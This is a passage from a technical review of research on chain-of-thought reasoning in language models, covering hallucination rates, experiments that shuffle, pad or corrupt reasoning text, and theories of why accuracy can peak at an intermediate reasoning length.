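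Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones. When asked what an invented term meant, GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning effort gave a made-up answer 54.8% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so 67.0% of the time. Four of the six ordinary models in the main comparison had rates below 30%, but Gemma 3 12B, also an ordinary model, had the highest rate of all, at 87.3%. These models differ in training, size and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models usually recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it existed. They failed mostly when the question assumed it existed.

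GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less often with medium reasoning effort than with low effort on all four types of question, for both terms and names of events and works. But many medium-effort responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and Jung and Gonen could count only the finished ones.

| GPT-OSS-20B, invented terms | Hallucinations, low effort | Hallucinations, medium effort | Finished responses, medium effort |
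|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it begin? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where is it from? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

Three quarters of the medium-effort responses to questions about place are missing, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on how many of them would have ended in an invention. The result for questions about meaning is more secure, because even if every unfinished response had ended in an invention, the medium-effort rate would be 52.5%, still slightly below the low-effort rate. With high effort, almost no responses finished outside the existence questions, so the experiment cannot show what happens at the largest budgets.

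Accuracy alone does not show how often a model invents an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately on its factual test, AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index that the firm released in October, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

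Even a ranking by hallucination rate would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because models also differ in which facts they have stored and how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty. Measuring that effect would require varying the reasoning effort of a single model and recording its wrong answers and refusals separately.

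## Experiments that replace, scramble or corrupt the reasoning text

Models give wrong answers more often after reasoning texts that contain false facts, but this correlation doesn't show that the false facts cause the wrong answers. Experimenters can test this by changing only the text and keeping the question and the model fixed. Any change in accuracy then comes from the change in the text.

Experimenters can alter a model's reasoning text because the model processes a passage in the same way whether or not it wrote the passage itself. But they can also insert text that the model would almost never write. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested 335 long rewrites of reasoning texts with a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed tokens based on the probability a model assigns them. The procedure rejected the first token of every rewrite, even when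 the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt. An unlikely first token doesn't mean that the rest of the passage is unlikely, but a model may respond to such texts in ways that are rare in normal use.

An experiment can also change several things at once. Deleting a text removes its content and the computation that the model does on its tokens, and a rewritten text may give away the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that many studies fail to separate the content of the text, the model's internal states and the amount of computation. The main explanations do make different predictions:

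| Change to the reasoning text | If its content matters | If only extra computation matters | If the answer is already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of the same length | The gain disappears | The gain remains | Little changes |
| Correct steps from a stronger model | Accuracy rises | Little changes | Little changes |
| A false step | Accuracy falls | Little changes | Little changes |

The information account is right only if useful content helps, and the error account only if faulty content harms, so both depend on the predictions in the first column. Wang instead favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states and that the text is only a partial record of it. Changing the text alone cannot test this view, because doing so also changes the internal states.

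### Content or extra computation

Wang and Reid summarise earlier research on whether meaningless text can help models. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that models could benefit from filler tokens on some algorithmic tasks, but only after training with detailed supervision. Gekhman and colleagues later found that Gemini-2.5-Flash could benefit from filler on factual questions without such training.

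Wang and Reid's main experiment compared responses that models wrote themselves, rather than artificial text. They sampled many responses to the same mathematics questions from each of 25 models and looked for pairs that followed the same plan, with one response at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A separate model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The table shows how much more accurate the longer responses were on MATH-500.

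| Models | Longer minus shorter | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| 13 other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| 5 models not trained to reason | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Extra length made almost no difference to most reasoning models. It raised some weaker models' scores on the easier GSM8K problems, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off. Without the matching, longer responses looked harmful because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly.

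These results are evidence against the idea that more computation is always better. But both responses in a pair were long enough to carry out the plan, so the comparison doesn't measure what a model gains from its first few hundred tokens. The matching also excludes long responses that abandoned one plan for another, where much of the harm should occur if longer reasoning hurts by adding errors.

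Wang and Reid also had a model label the extra material in the longer responses without telling it which response was correct. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer response was correct than when it was wrong. Checking steps were more common when it was correct, both in the DeepSeek models and in the other reasoning models. This finding is correlational, but it suggests that extra text helps when it checks the answer.

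In another experiment, Qwen3-32B wrote correct solutions at several lengths, and the experimenters padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Padding changed the accuracy of six models by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the short version alone. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a fuller explanation of about the same length than with the padded version. Content therefore mattered much more than length, although the paper's claim that filler recovered none of the benefit is slightly too strong.

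Filler could add less here than on factual questions because the short version already contained the reasoning, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared filler with no reasoning.

### Shuffled reasoning

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) examines which features of the reasoning text a model uses when it answers. One model wrote the reasoning, Wang and Wei altered it, and a second model (sometimes a copy of the first) read the altered text and answered. They tested eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The table shows one pairing on MMLU-Pro, MedQA (a medical exam), and MATH-Hard (difficult competition problems).

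| Text given to the answering model | MMLU-Pro | MedQA | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.8% | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| All words shuffled | 66.3% | 83.6% | 33.3% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 75.9% | 86.6% | 57.8% |
| Sentences shuffled | 79.2% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Original reasoning | 79.7% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered. Shuffling all the words still produced 55% of the gain on MMLU-Pro and 36% on MATH-Hard. Keeping neighbouring words together restored much of the rest of the gain, perhaps because a number or a negation means little without the words around it.

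Wikipedia passages matched to the reasoning in topic and approximate length produced almost no gain, so neither extra computation nor a reminder of the topic can explain the benefit of the shuffled reasoning. Wang and Wei also tested whether the model was copying the answer. Removing every sentence that declared an answer barely changed accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time.

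These controls don't remove every clue. Reasoning about a multiple-choice question may support the correct option throughout, and shuffled mathematics still contains the numbers that the first model calculated. The experiment measures how much a model can extract from finished reasoning, but order may still be essential for producing that reasoning. In the cafeteria problem, a model needs the 3 from 23 − 20 before it can write 3 + 6 = 9, but another model can find the 9 anywhere in the shuffled text.

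The information account correctly predicts that the words help and that the Wikipedia passages do not. The success of shuffled sentences is some evidence against the stronger claim that the model follows the argument from beginning to end when it chooses its final answer.

### Whether the model already has its answer

A more sceptical explanation is that the model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, and the text only justifies it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models that had no special training in reasoning. The two-choice questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

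The experimenters recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's state aligned with w. They judged the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, 0.81–0.96 on sports and 0.69–0.88 on logic.

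The model's state before reasoning therefore contains a great deal of information about its eventual answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has already settled on that answer. If a sentence about the Second World War mentions an iPhone, for example, the answer is easy to predict from the question, however the model reaches it. Predictability is also only loosely related to how much reasoning helps. Answers were much easier to predict on sports than on logic, but reasoning raised accuracy by similar amounts on average, 9.4 points on sports and 9.7 on logic.

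To test whether the direction w affects answers, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's state at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In some cases the model invented a supporting premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others it reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning.

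This experiment has two weaknesses. The push also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it could have changed the answer without affecting any earlier decision. It often damaged the reasoning in general, too. In a sample of 200 responses with changed answers, a judge model found that 108 contained false premises and reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The replacement tests are easier to interpret. For each combination of model and task, the experimenters took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then replaced the reasoning with a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer but did not state it.

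| Task | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social questions | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The ellipsis results show that the models rarely needed the reasoning on these questions, not that they ignored it. On anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly predictable in advance, yet substituting wrong reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but open to revision.

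The sceptical explanation works best for easy questions, where reasoning has little to add. It has less support in models trained to reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and the push changed few answers on any task.

### Supplying useful steps

If the content of reasoning matters, good steps should help even when another model wrote them. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, first measured how useful each part of a text is to the model that wrote it. They define the potential of a partial reasoning text as the probability that the model, continuing from that point, will reach the correct answer:

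potential(c₁…cₜ) = P(final answer is correct | question, c₁…cₜ),

where c₁…cₜ are the tokens so far. To estimate it, they had the model complete the text 128 times and counted the correct answers. Targeted gain, by contrast, uses the probability of the correct answer if the model has to answer immediately. A step that sets up a useful equation could raise the potential a great deal while doing little for an immediate answer.

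Bachmann and colleagues prove that, averaged over texts that end in the correct answer, the potential never falls from one token to the next. This follows from selecting the successful texts, so it does not show that reasoning steadily accumulates information. Suppose that the potential is 0.5 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The average over all texts stays at 0.5, but four fifths of the successful texts pass through 0.8, so their average rises to 0.68.

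The potential rose much less steadily within individual successful texts. On the 2024 AIME, it rose steadily in only 15–45% of them, depending on the model, and dropped sharply at some point in 5–41%. Each estimate uses 128 completions and has a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain the small dips but not easily the large ones. The paper links sharp drops with reasoning models, but its own figures don't support this. Drops occurred in 40% of texts from Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, and in 18% of texts from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

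In one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that was valid but gave too loose a bound, and this distraction sharply lowered the potential. The potential rose when the model identified a symmetry, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. Reasoning that reaches the correct answer can therefore contain both gain and noise, as both accounts would predict.

The most useful steps were sometimes ones a person would find easy. In a problem about a woman's walking speed, Qwen2.5-1.5B's potential changed little as it set up and solved the main equations. It rose sharply when the model substituted the result into an earlier equation, a simple step that it often got wrong. This makes sense if the usable information in a step depends on the model reading it, since a step adds most where that model is unreliable.

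Some texts had almost no potential until the very end, usually because the model had guessed the answer. Such guesses can inflate pass@k, which counts a correct answer however the model reached it. Bachmann and colleagues also built texts by sampling several versions of each passage and keeping the one with the highest potential. Potential rose much more steadily in these texts, so the detours were not essential to solving the problems. The method requires the correct answer, so it cannot be used on questions whose answers are unknown.

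In the transfer experiment, weaker models continued reasoning that a stronger model had started. Qwen3-0.6B received the beginnings of texts by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B received the beginnings of short solutions by Qwen3-235B on the 2024 AIME. As little as 20% of the text raised accuracy significantly, including on problems the weaker model had not solved before. Transfer worked better within a model family, but Qwen3-0.6B also benefited from text by GPT-OSS-20B, which has a very different style.

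One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A competition problem becomes easy with the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

For example, with n = 28, the identity turns 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 into 869². A weak model may be able to use the identity but not find it.

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the transfer, because the weaker models could already write their own reasoning. The early gains are the most persuasive evidence, since a longer excerpt may already contain the answer. However, the useful information came from another model, as in the programming tests by Jin and colleagues, so the results provide little evidence about what a model gains from its own reasoning.

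### Supplying faulty steps

The first large tests of faulty reasoning put the mistakes in the worked examples before the question. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called NoRa. Its problems include base-9 addition, where the digits run from 0 to 8, so 86 + 57 = 154. The researchers inserted either irrelevant facts, such as the names of the oceans, or false steps, such as "5 + 9 = 14", into the examples' reasoning but kept the final answers correct. Each prompt gave GPT-3.5, a model that is now obsolete, three examples before the question.

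| Inserted steps per example | Accuracy, irrelevant steps | Accuracy, false steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

False steps did much more harm than irrelevant ones, as the error account predicts. Taking a vote among several responses raised accuracy to 61.5% with clean examples but only to 7.5% with six false steps. Voting removes random mistakes, but here the examples pushed every response towards the same mistakes. The errors in these tests still differ from ordinary reasoning errors, because the model picks up a faulty method from the examples before it starts reasoning.

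Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, inserted errors into the model's own reasoning. They took correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and began a new reasoning text with the rest. In the faulty version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

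| Model | Accuracy, correct opening | Accuracy, altered number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This is close to the causal test that the studies of recalled facts lacked. The two openings were almost identical in length and wording, so the altered number must have caused the losses of 66 and 34 points. But the test is harsh because the number was the final answer and the rest of the solution seemed to support it. A mistake in an early calculation might be easier to correct.

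In the first column of results, Qwen3-8B started from a correct and nearly complete solution, wrote about 7,900 more tokens and still gave a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. The word "Alternatively" prompts the model to try something else, so the experiment may exaggerate how often a model abandons a good solution.

Naturally occurring errors did less damage. Liao and colleagues collected wrong openings by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition problems. They kept only openings from which neither that model nor its 14-billion-parameter relative recovered, which left 53 problems. Most of the eight models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when continuing from these openings rather than starting afresh, or about two to six answers. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% in both conditions. Models often failed these problems even without a faulty opening,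 so they had less accuracy to lose.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted longer passages into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of passage:

- rambling with no information about the problem
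- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that ended in a wrong answer

The models could continue reasoning after the passage, so they had a chance to recover. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, by 92% in the worst case, though rambling did comparatively little harm. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong attempts and full-length solutions to the altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but only to about half its normal level at most. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

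The error account predicts that models will often inherit a wrong answer, but not the results for unrelated passages. When asked, the models could nearly always identify these passages as irrelevant, but they often failed to abandon them while reasoning. When the experimenters inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed the same tendency. A larger model should have more knowledge and make fewer errors, so neither account explains why it would recover less well.

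Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after these short passages. In 28, the model continued with the unrelated topic, and in the other two it returned to the original question but made mistakes. It paused to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check its current line of reasoning. Larger models may be better at continuing whatever text they have started, which would be a disadvantage here. A model solving a polynomial problem would almost never begin by discussing photosynthesis, though, so these failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

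### Misleading information with thinking on and off

False information can also come from the prompt, for example when a search system retrieves an unreliable page. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, tested whether thinking protects a model from such information. They took 6,828 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science and language questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write short helpful, irrelevant and misleading background texts for each. One misleading text, placed before a question whose correct answer was "paradox", defined a paradox as an exaggeration. Two hybrid models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, answered the questions with thinking off and on.

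| Background in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% | 96.22% | 70.09% | 83.06% |
| One helpful text | 90.28% | 97.06% | 81.62% | 89.29% |
| One irrelevant text | 85.52% | 94.73% | 73.27% | 82.51% |
| One misleading text | 76.20% | 79.87% | 69.70% | 71.15% |
| Two misleading texts | 74.87% | 77.03% | 63.59% | 62.48% |
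| One helpful and one misleading | 85.76% | 93.01% | 74.40% | 83.26% |

Zhao and colleagues found that misleading text reduced accuracy more with thinking on than with it off. Two misleading texts lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 19.2 points with thinking and 11.5 without. The researchers conclude that thinking amplifies the harm from misleading information. But accuracy was higher with thinking to begin with, and misleading text removed most of that advantage rather than all of it. Thinking still gave the better result in every condition except one, Hunyuan-7B with two misleading texts.

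Both accounts help explain this. Thinking lets a model apply a definition or rule to the question, which helps when the rule is true but is useless or harmful when it is false. With thinking on, adding a helpful text alongside a misleading one raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 79.87% to 93.01%, so the model could often reject a false statement when the prompt also contained a true one. Part of the harm may also come from the model following the prompt, which presented every text as background knowledge.

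With no background text, thinking repaired far more answers than it damaged. The last two columns follow from the shares that the study reports.

| Model | Repaired, all questions | Damaged, all questions | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.91% | 1.05% | 80.0% | 1.2% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 20.45% | 7.50% | 68.4% | 10.7% |

Zhao and colleagues sorted the damaged answers, about 70 for Qwen3-8B and 510 for Hunyuan-7B, into five classes:

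- The model concentrated on a minor detail and missed the main point.
- It recalled a correct rule but applied it where it didn't fit.
- It relied on a false fact.
- It considered several interpretations and failed to choose the most relevant one.
- It reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer.

The first two classes were prominent in both models, and false facts were more common in Hunyuan-7B. Most of the classes fit the error account if "error" includes false statements and poor judgement about what matters. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer fits neither account, because the text contained the information the model needed and no mistakes.

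## Why accuracy can rise and then fall as reasoning gets longer

Each additional step of reasoning can raise a model's accuracy if it is useful or lower it if it is faulty. Several theories hold that the benefits come mostly early and the harm mostly late. Each question would then have a best length of reasoning, and accuracy plotted against length would form an upside-down U. Researchers have measured curves with this shape, but some of the theories meant to explain them don't produce one.

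### Reasoning as a series of noisy corrections

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe reasoning as a belief that moves a little at each step. In their theory the belief is a list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show how it works. Let y be the correct answer and mₖ the belief after step k. Each step produces a piece of evidence,

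gₖ = α(y − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ.

The difference y − mₖ₋₁ is the error that remains, and α measures how well the step is aimed at it. A step with α = 1 points to the correct answer, a step with α = 0 is irrelevant, and a step with a negative α points the wrong way. The term εₖ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and it represents hallucinations and accidents of sampling. The belief then moves by a fraction γ of the evidence:

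mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γgₖ.

Subtracting y from both sides gives the error eₖ = mₖ − y after each step:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ + γεₖ.

Each step therefore shrinks the existing error and adds new noise. Jin and colleagues divide the expected squared error after N steps into the remaining initial error, the accumulated noise, and a term Δ(N) from variation in α between steps. They argue that the first part falls as N grows while the other two rise, so the total must reach a minimum at some length N* and then increase.

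### Why constant noise gives no best length

The claim is easy to test when α, γ and σ are the same at every step and Δ(N) is zero. Let r = 1 − γα. The noise is independent of the earlier error, so the expected squared error follows

Eₖ = r²Eₖ₋₁ + γ²σ².

If the initial squared error is b, the solution is

E_N = c + (b − c)r²ᴺ, where c = γ²σ²/(1 − r²).

The constant c is a noise floor, the level at which each step adds as much error as it removes. Since r²ᴺ shrinks steadily towards zero, the error moves from b towards c without reversing direction. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ = 1, c is about 0.39.

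| Steps | Squared error, poor start (b = 2) | Squared error, good start (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.389 |

In this version of the theory, reasoning of any length helps if the initial error is above the floor and hurts if it is below, so no intermediate length is best.

The accumulated noise grows, as Jin and colleagues say, but it levels off at c because each step also shrinks the noise left by earlier steps. Their proof assumes that the noise grows without limit, although a remark in the same appendix gives the limit. They also derive a formula for the best length when the step size is constant. For the poor start above, the formula gives two steps, but a third step reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.47. The formula gives the number of steps at which the remaining initial error has shrunk to the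 size of the floor, not the number that minimizes the total error.

If α is zero, the steps do no good and noise accumulates without limit, so the error rises from the beginning.

### What the extra term would have to do

That leaves Δ(N), which Jin and colleagues assume never decreases. Suppose α varies independently from step to step with variance τ². The average of (1 − γα)² is then r² + γ²τ², so the squared error follows the same kind of equation as before with a larger multiplier, and still moves in only one direction.

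With τ² = 0.2 and the poor start, the expected error falls from 2 to 1.07, 0.69 and 0.53 over the first three steps, and eventually to 0.42. Subtracting the values for constant α gives Δ(N), which rises from 0 to 0.10 after one step and then falls towards 0.03. So the assumption that Δ(N) never decreases is wrong for the kind of variation the theory describes.

To create a U-shape, Δ(N) would have to keep growing after the rest of the error had levelled off. Its increase at each step would eventually have to exceed

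(b − c)(1 − r²)r²ᴺ,

which is the amount the other terms still fall. An extra 0.02 per step would be enough in the example, and the error would then be lowest after four steps. Random variation in α doesn't supply this growth.

A U-shape can arise if later steps are worse than earlier ones. The floor can also be written as

c = γσ²/(α(2 − γα)),

so it rises if the steps become noisier, larger or less well aimed. If the variance of the noise quadrupled after the fifth step, the floor would jump from 0.39 to 1.56, and an error that had already fallen to 0.40 would climb towards it. The theory then needs a reason for reasoning to deteriorate as it continues.

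### How an average can peak when no question does

A similar result holds for answers that are either right or wrong. If every step repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example, accuracy moves towards the break-even value of 75% without reversing direction.

Average accuracy on a test can rise and then fall as reasoning gets longer, even if accuracy on each question only rises or only falls. For example, half of the questions might be hard and half easy. Longer reasoning could quickly raise accuracy on the hard questions from 20% towards 80%, while slowly lowering it on the easy ones from 100% towards 70%.

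| Steps | Hard questions | Easy questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 97.0% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

Average accuracy peaks after about four steps, even though the model answers easy questions best without reasoning steps and improves on hard ones with every additional step. A peak in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual questions have a best length. Researchers have to test the same questions at many lengths to find out whether they do.

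### Hidden rules in games

Jin and colleagues tested reasoning on four games with altered rules: chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game. In each chess transcript, four kinds of piece followed ordinary rules, such as moving any distance diagonally, and four followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. A model read about ten to twelve rounds of play and then had to state the rules. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the real one three times, and the majority verdict determined whether it was marked correct.

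Most of the eight models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the special chess rule just described, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues report that the reasoning models also scored lower than the non-reasoning models on special rules in the other games.

These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because no model played with its reasoning switched off. For example, the comparison was between a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also both played and judged, so it may have been more willing to accept rules worded in its own style.

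Two people labelled each failed reasoning text from three of the reasoning models. Depending on the game and model, 79–95% of the failures came from mistakes in working out the rule, such as inventing a constraint or generalising from too few moves. The most common mistake was needless arithmetic. One model calculated the straight-line distance of each chess move and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within about eight squares.

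Failures in the final summary, which the theory attributes to stopping too early or too late, made up only 1–8%, and some of these had nothing to do with length. In Jin and colleagues' example, the model correctly worked out that a piece finished with a diagonal shift, then wrote "vertical" in its answer. The games therefore provide evidence of faulty steps but very little that reasoning has a best length.

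Jin and colleagues also limited the reasoning models to 1,000 tokens and told them to stop once the answer was clear, which brought moderate gains in all four games. This compares each model with itself, but the instructions changed along with the length of the reasoning. Combining the limit with a fixed sequence of steps and worked examples that avoided arithmetic raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20–40%.

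### More steps, more chances to fail

In a simpler theory, a response is correct only if every step is correct. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) calls the build-up of mistakes "snowball errors". It compares each step with an ideal step and counts the step as correct if the difference in quality is below a threshold. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step response has only a 37% chance of being correct.

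This definition counts reasoning as incorrect if it contains any faulty step, even when the model notices the mistake, fixes it and answers correctly. The chance that every step is correct can only fall as steps are added, so the theory must also include some benefit of longer reasoning to explain why accuracy would rise at first.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, supply the benefit by considering the size of the steps. Dividing a task into more steps makes each one easier. In the simplest version of their theory, the chance of an error in one step is

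error per step = T/(NM),

where T is the difficulty of the task, N the number of steps and M the ability of the model. By itself, this formula only makes accuracy rise with N, because the steps become easier faster than their number adds risk. A fall requires some cost that does not shrink with the size of the step. Suppose that T/M is 0.5, so that the model would fail half the time in a single step, and that each step has an additional 1% chance of going wrong however small it is.

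| Number of steps | Accuracy without the fixed cost | Accuracy with the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 56.3% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 49.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.6% |

Here a single question does have a best length, four steps. In this account, accuracy rises at first because adding steps makes each one easier, then falls because every step adds another chance of error. If the fixed chance of error per step is q, the best length is roughly (T/M)/√(2q) steps, so it doubles when the difficulty T doubles and halves when the model's ability M doubles. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the best length depends on both the task and the model.

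The risk of an error at each step could also grow as the text gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose in *The Deterministic Horizon* that a model becomes worse at keeping track of its earlier results. For GPT-4o, their fitted formula puts the chance of an error at step d at 0.02 + 0.001d, which is 3% at the tenth step and 5% at the thirtieth. The theory of Jin and colleagues does not include this kind of deterioration.

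Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to results on puzzles that require rearranging a sequence with a fixed set of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed at least ten moves, 34% of those that needed thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than fifty. The formula matches these figures well. But puzzles that need more moves are also harder, and the experiment did not vary the length of reasoning on the same puzzle. The results show accuracy falling as difficulty increases, but they do not show the initial rise.

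### An update rule that eventually overshoots

Error can also fall and then rise without any random noise. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this with a task simple enough to solve exactly. A small attention network, built from the component that lets language models combine information from different parts of a text, has to find D hidden numbers. It receives L examples, each containing D inputs and their sum weighted by the hidden numbers. Training on M such tasks teaches the network a rule for improving an estimate. On a new task, it applies the rule repeatedly and adds each estimate to its input, much as a language model adds each written reasoning step.

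Each application of the rule multiplies the error by the same matrix. If training has covered too few tasks, the rule is slightly wrong, and this matrix can shrink the error in most directions while enlarging it in others. In a simplified case with two components, suppose one component's squared error starts at 1 and shrinks by 75% at each step, while the other's starts at 0.01 and grows by 44%.

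| Steps | Shrinking component | Growing component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.014 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.383 |

The total error is lowest after three steps and passes its starting value after thirteen. A single multiplier could not produce this pattern, because it would either always shrink the error or always enlarge it.

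Takanami and Pehlevan calculate how much training prevents this overthinking. If the training examples contain no noise and a = L/D is greater than 1, the critical number of training tasks per hidden number is

1 + (a + 3)/(a(a − 1)).

With twice as many examples as hidden numbers, overthinking occurs when there are fewer than 3.5 training tasks per hidden number. With four times as many examples, that threshold drops to about 1.6. Just below the threshold, the best number of reasoning steps is inversely proportional to the shortfall in training tasks, so halving the shortfall doubles the best number of steps.

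With enough training, the error falls towards a limit instead. The limit is zero if there are more examples than hidden numbers. If there are only half as many examples as hidden numbers, the limit is at least half of the initial error, because the examples do not contain enough information to determine the answer, however long the reasoning is.

Networks closer to those in real language models showed the same patterns in small experiments with 50 hidden numbers. Of these theories, this one most clearly shows a true U-shape. Its steps still refine a list of numbers, as Takanami and Pehlevan acknowledge, and they involve no recalled facts or written arguments. The theory supports the idea that repeating an imperfect method can first reduce error and then amplify it, but it can't be used to calculate the best reasoning length for a question in words.

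### Length as underfitting and overfitting

In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) explain the rise and fall in accuracy by analogy with underfitting and overfitting in machine learning. A statistical model underfits when it is too simple to capture a pattern and overfits when it captures accidental details of its data. Similarly, they argue, short reasoning is too noisy to reach the solution reliably, while long reasoning depends too much on the details of a particular prompt.

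If the noise in each step is proportional to 1/L, where L is the length of the reasoning, then the expected error is provably below the sum of a constant and two terms that vary with L. The term for random drift away from the solution shrinks like 1/L, while the term for dependence on the prompt grows like √(L log L). This upper bound on the error therefore falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer.

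But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. A constant error could stay below a bound that falls and then rises with length. The bound also becomes infinite as the noise approaches zero, although models that always choose the most likely next token often answer correctly.

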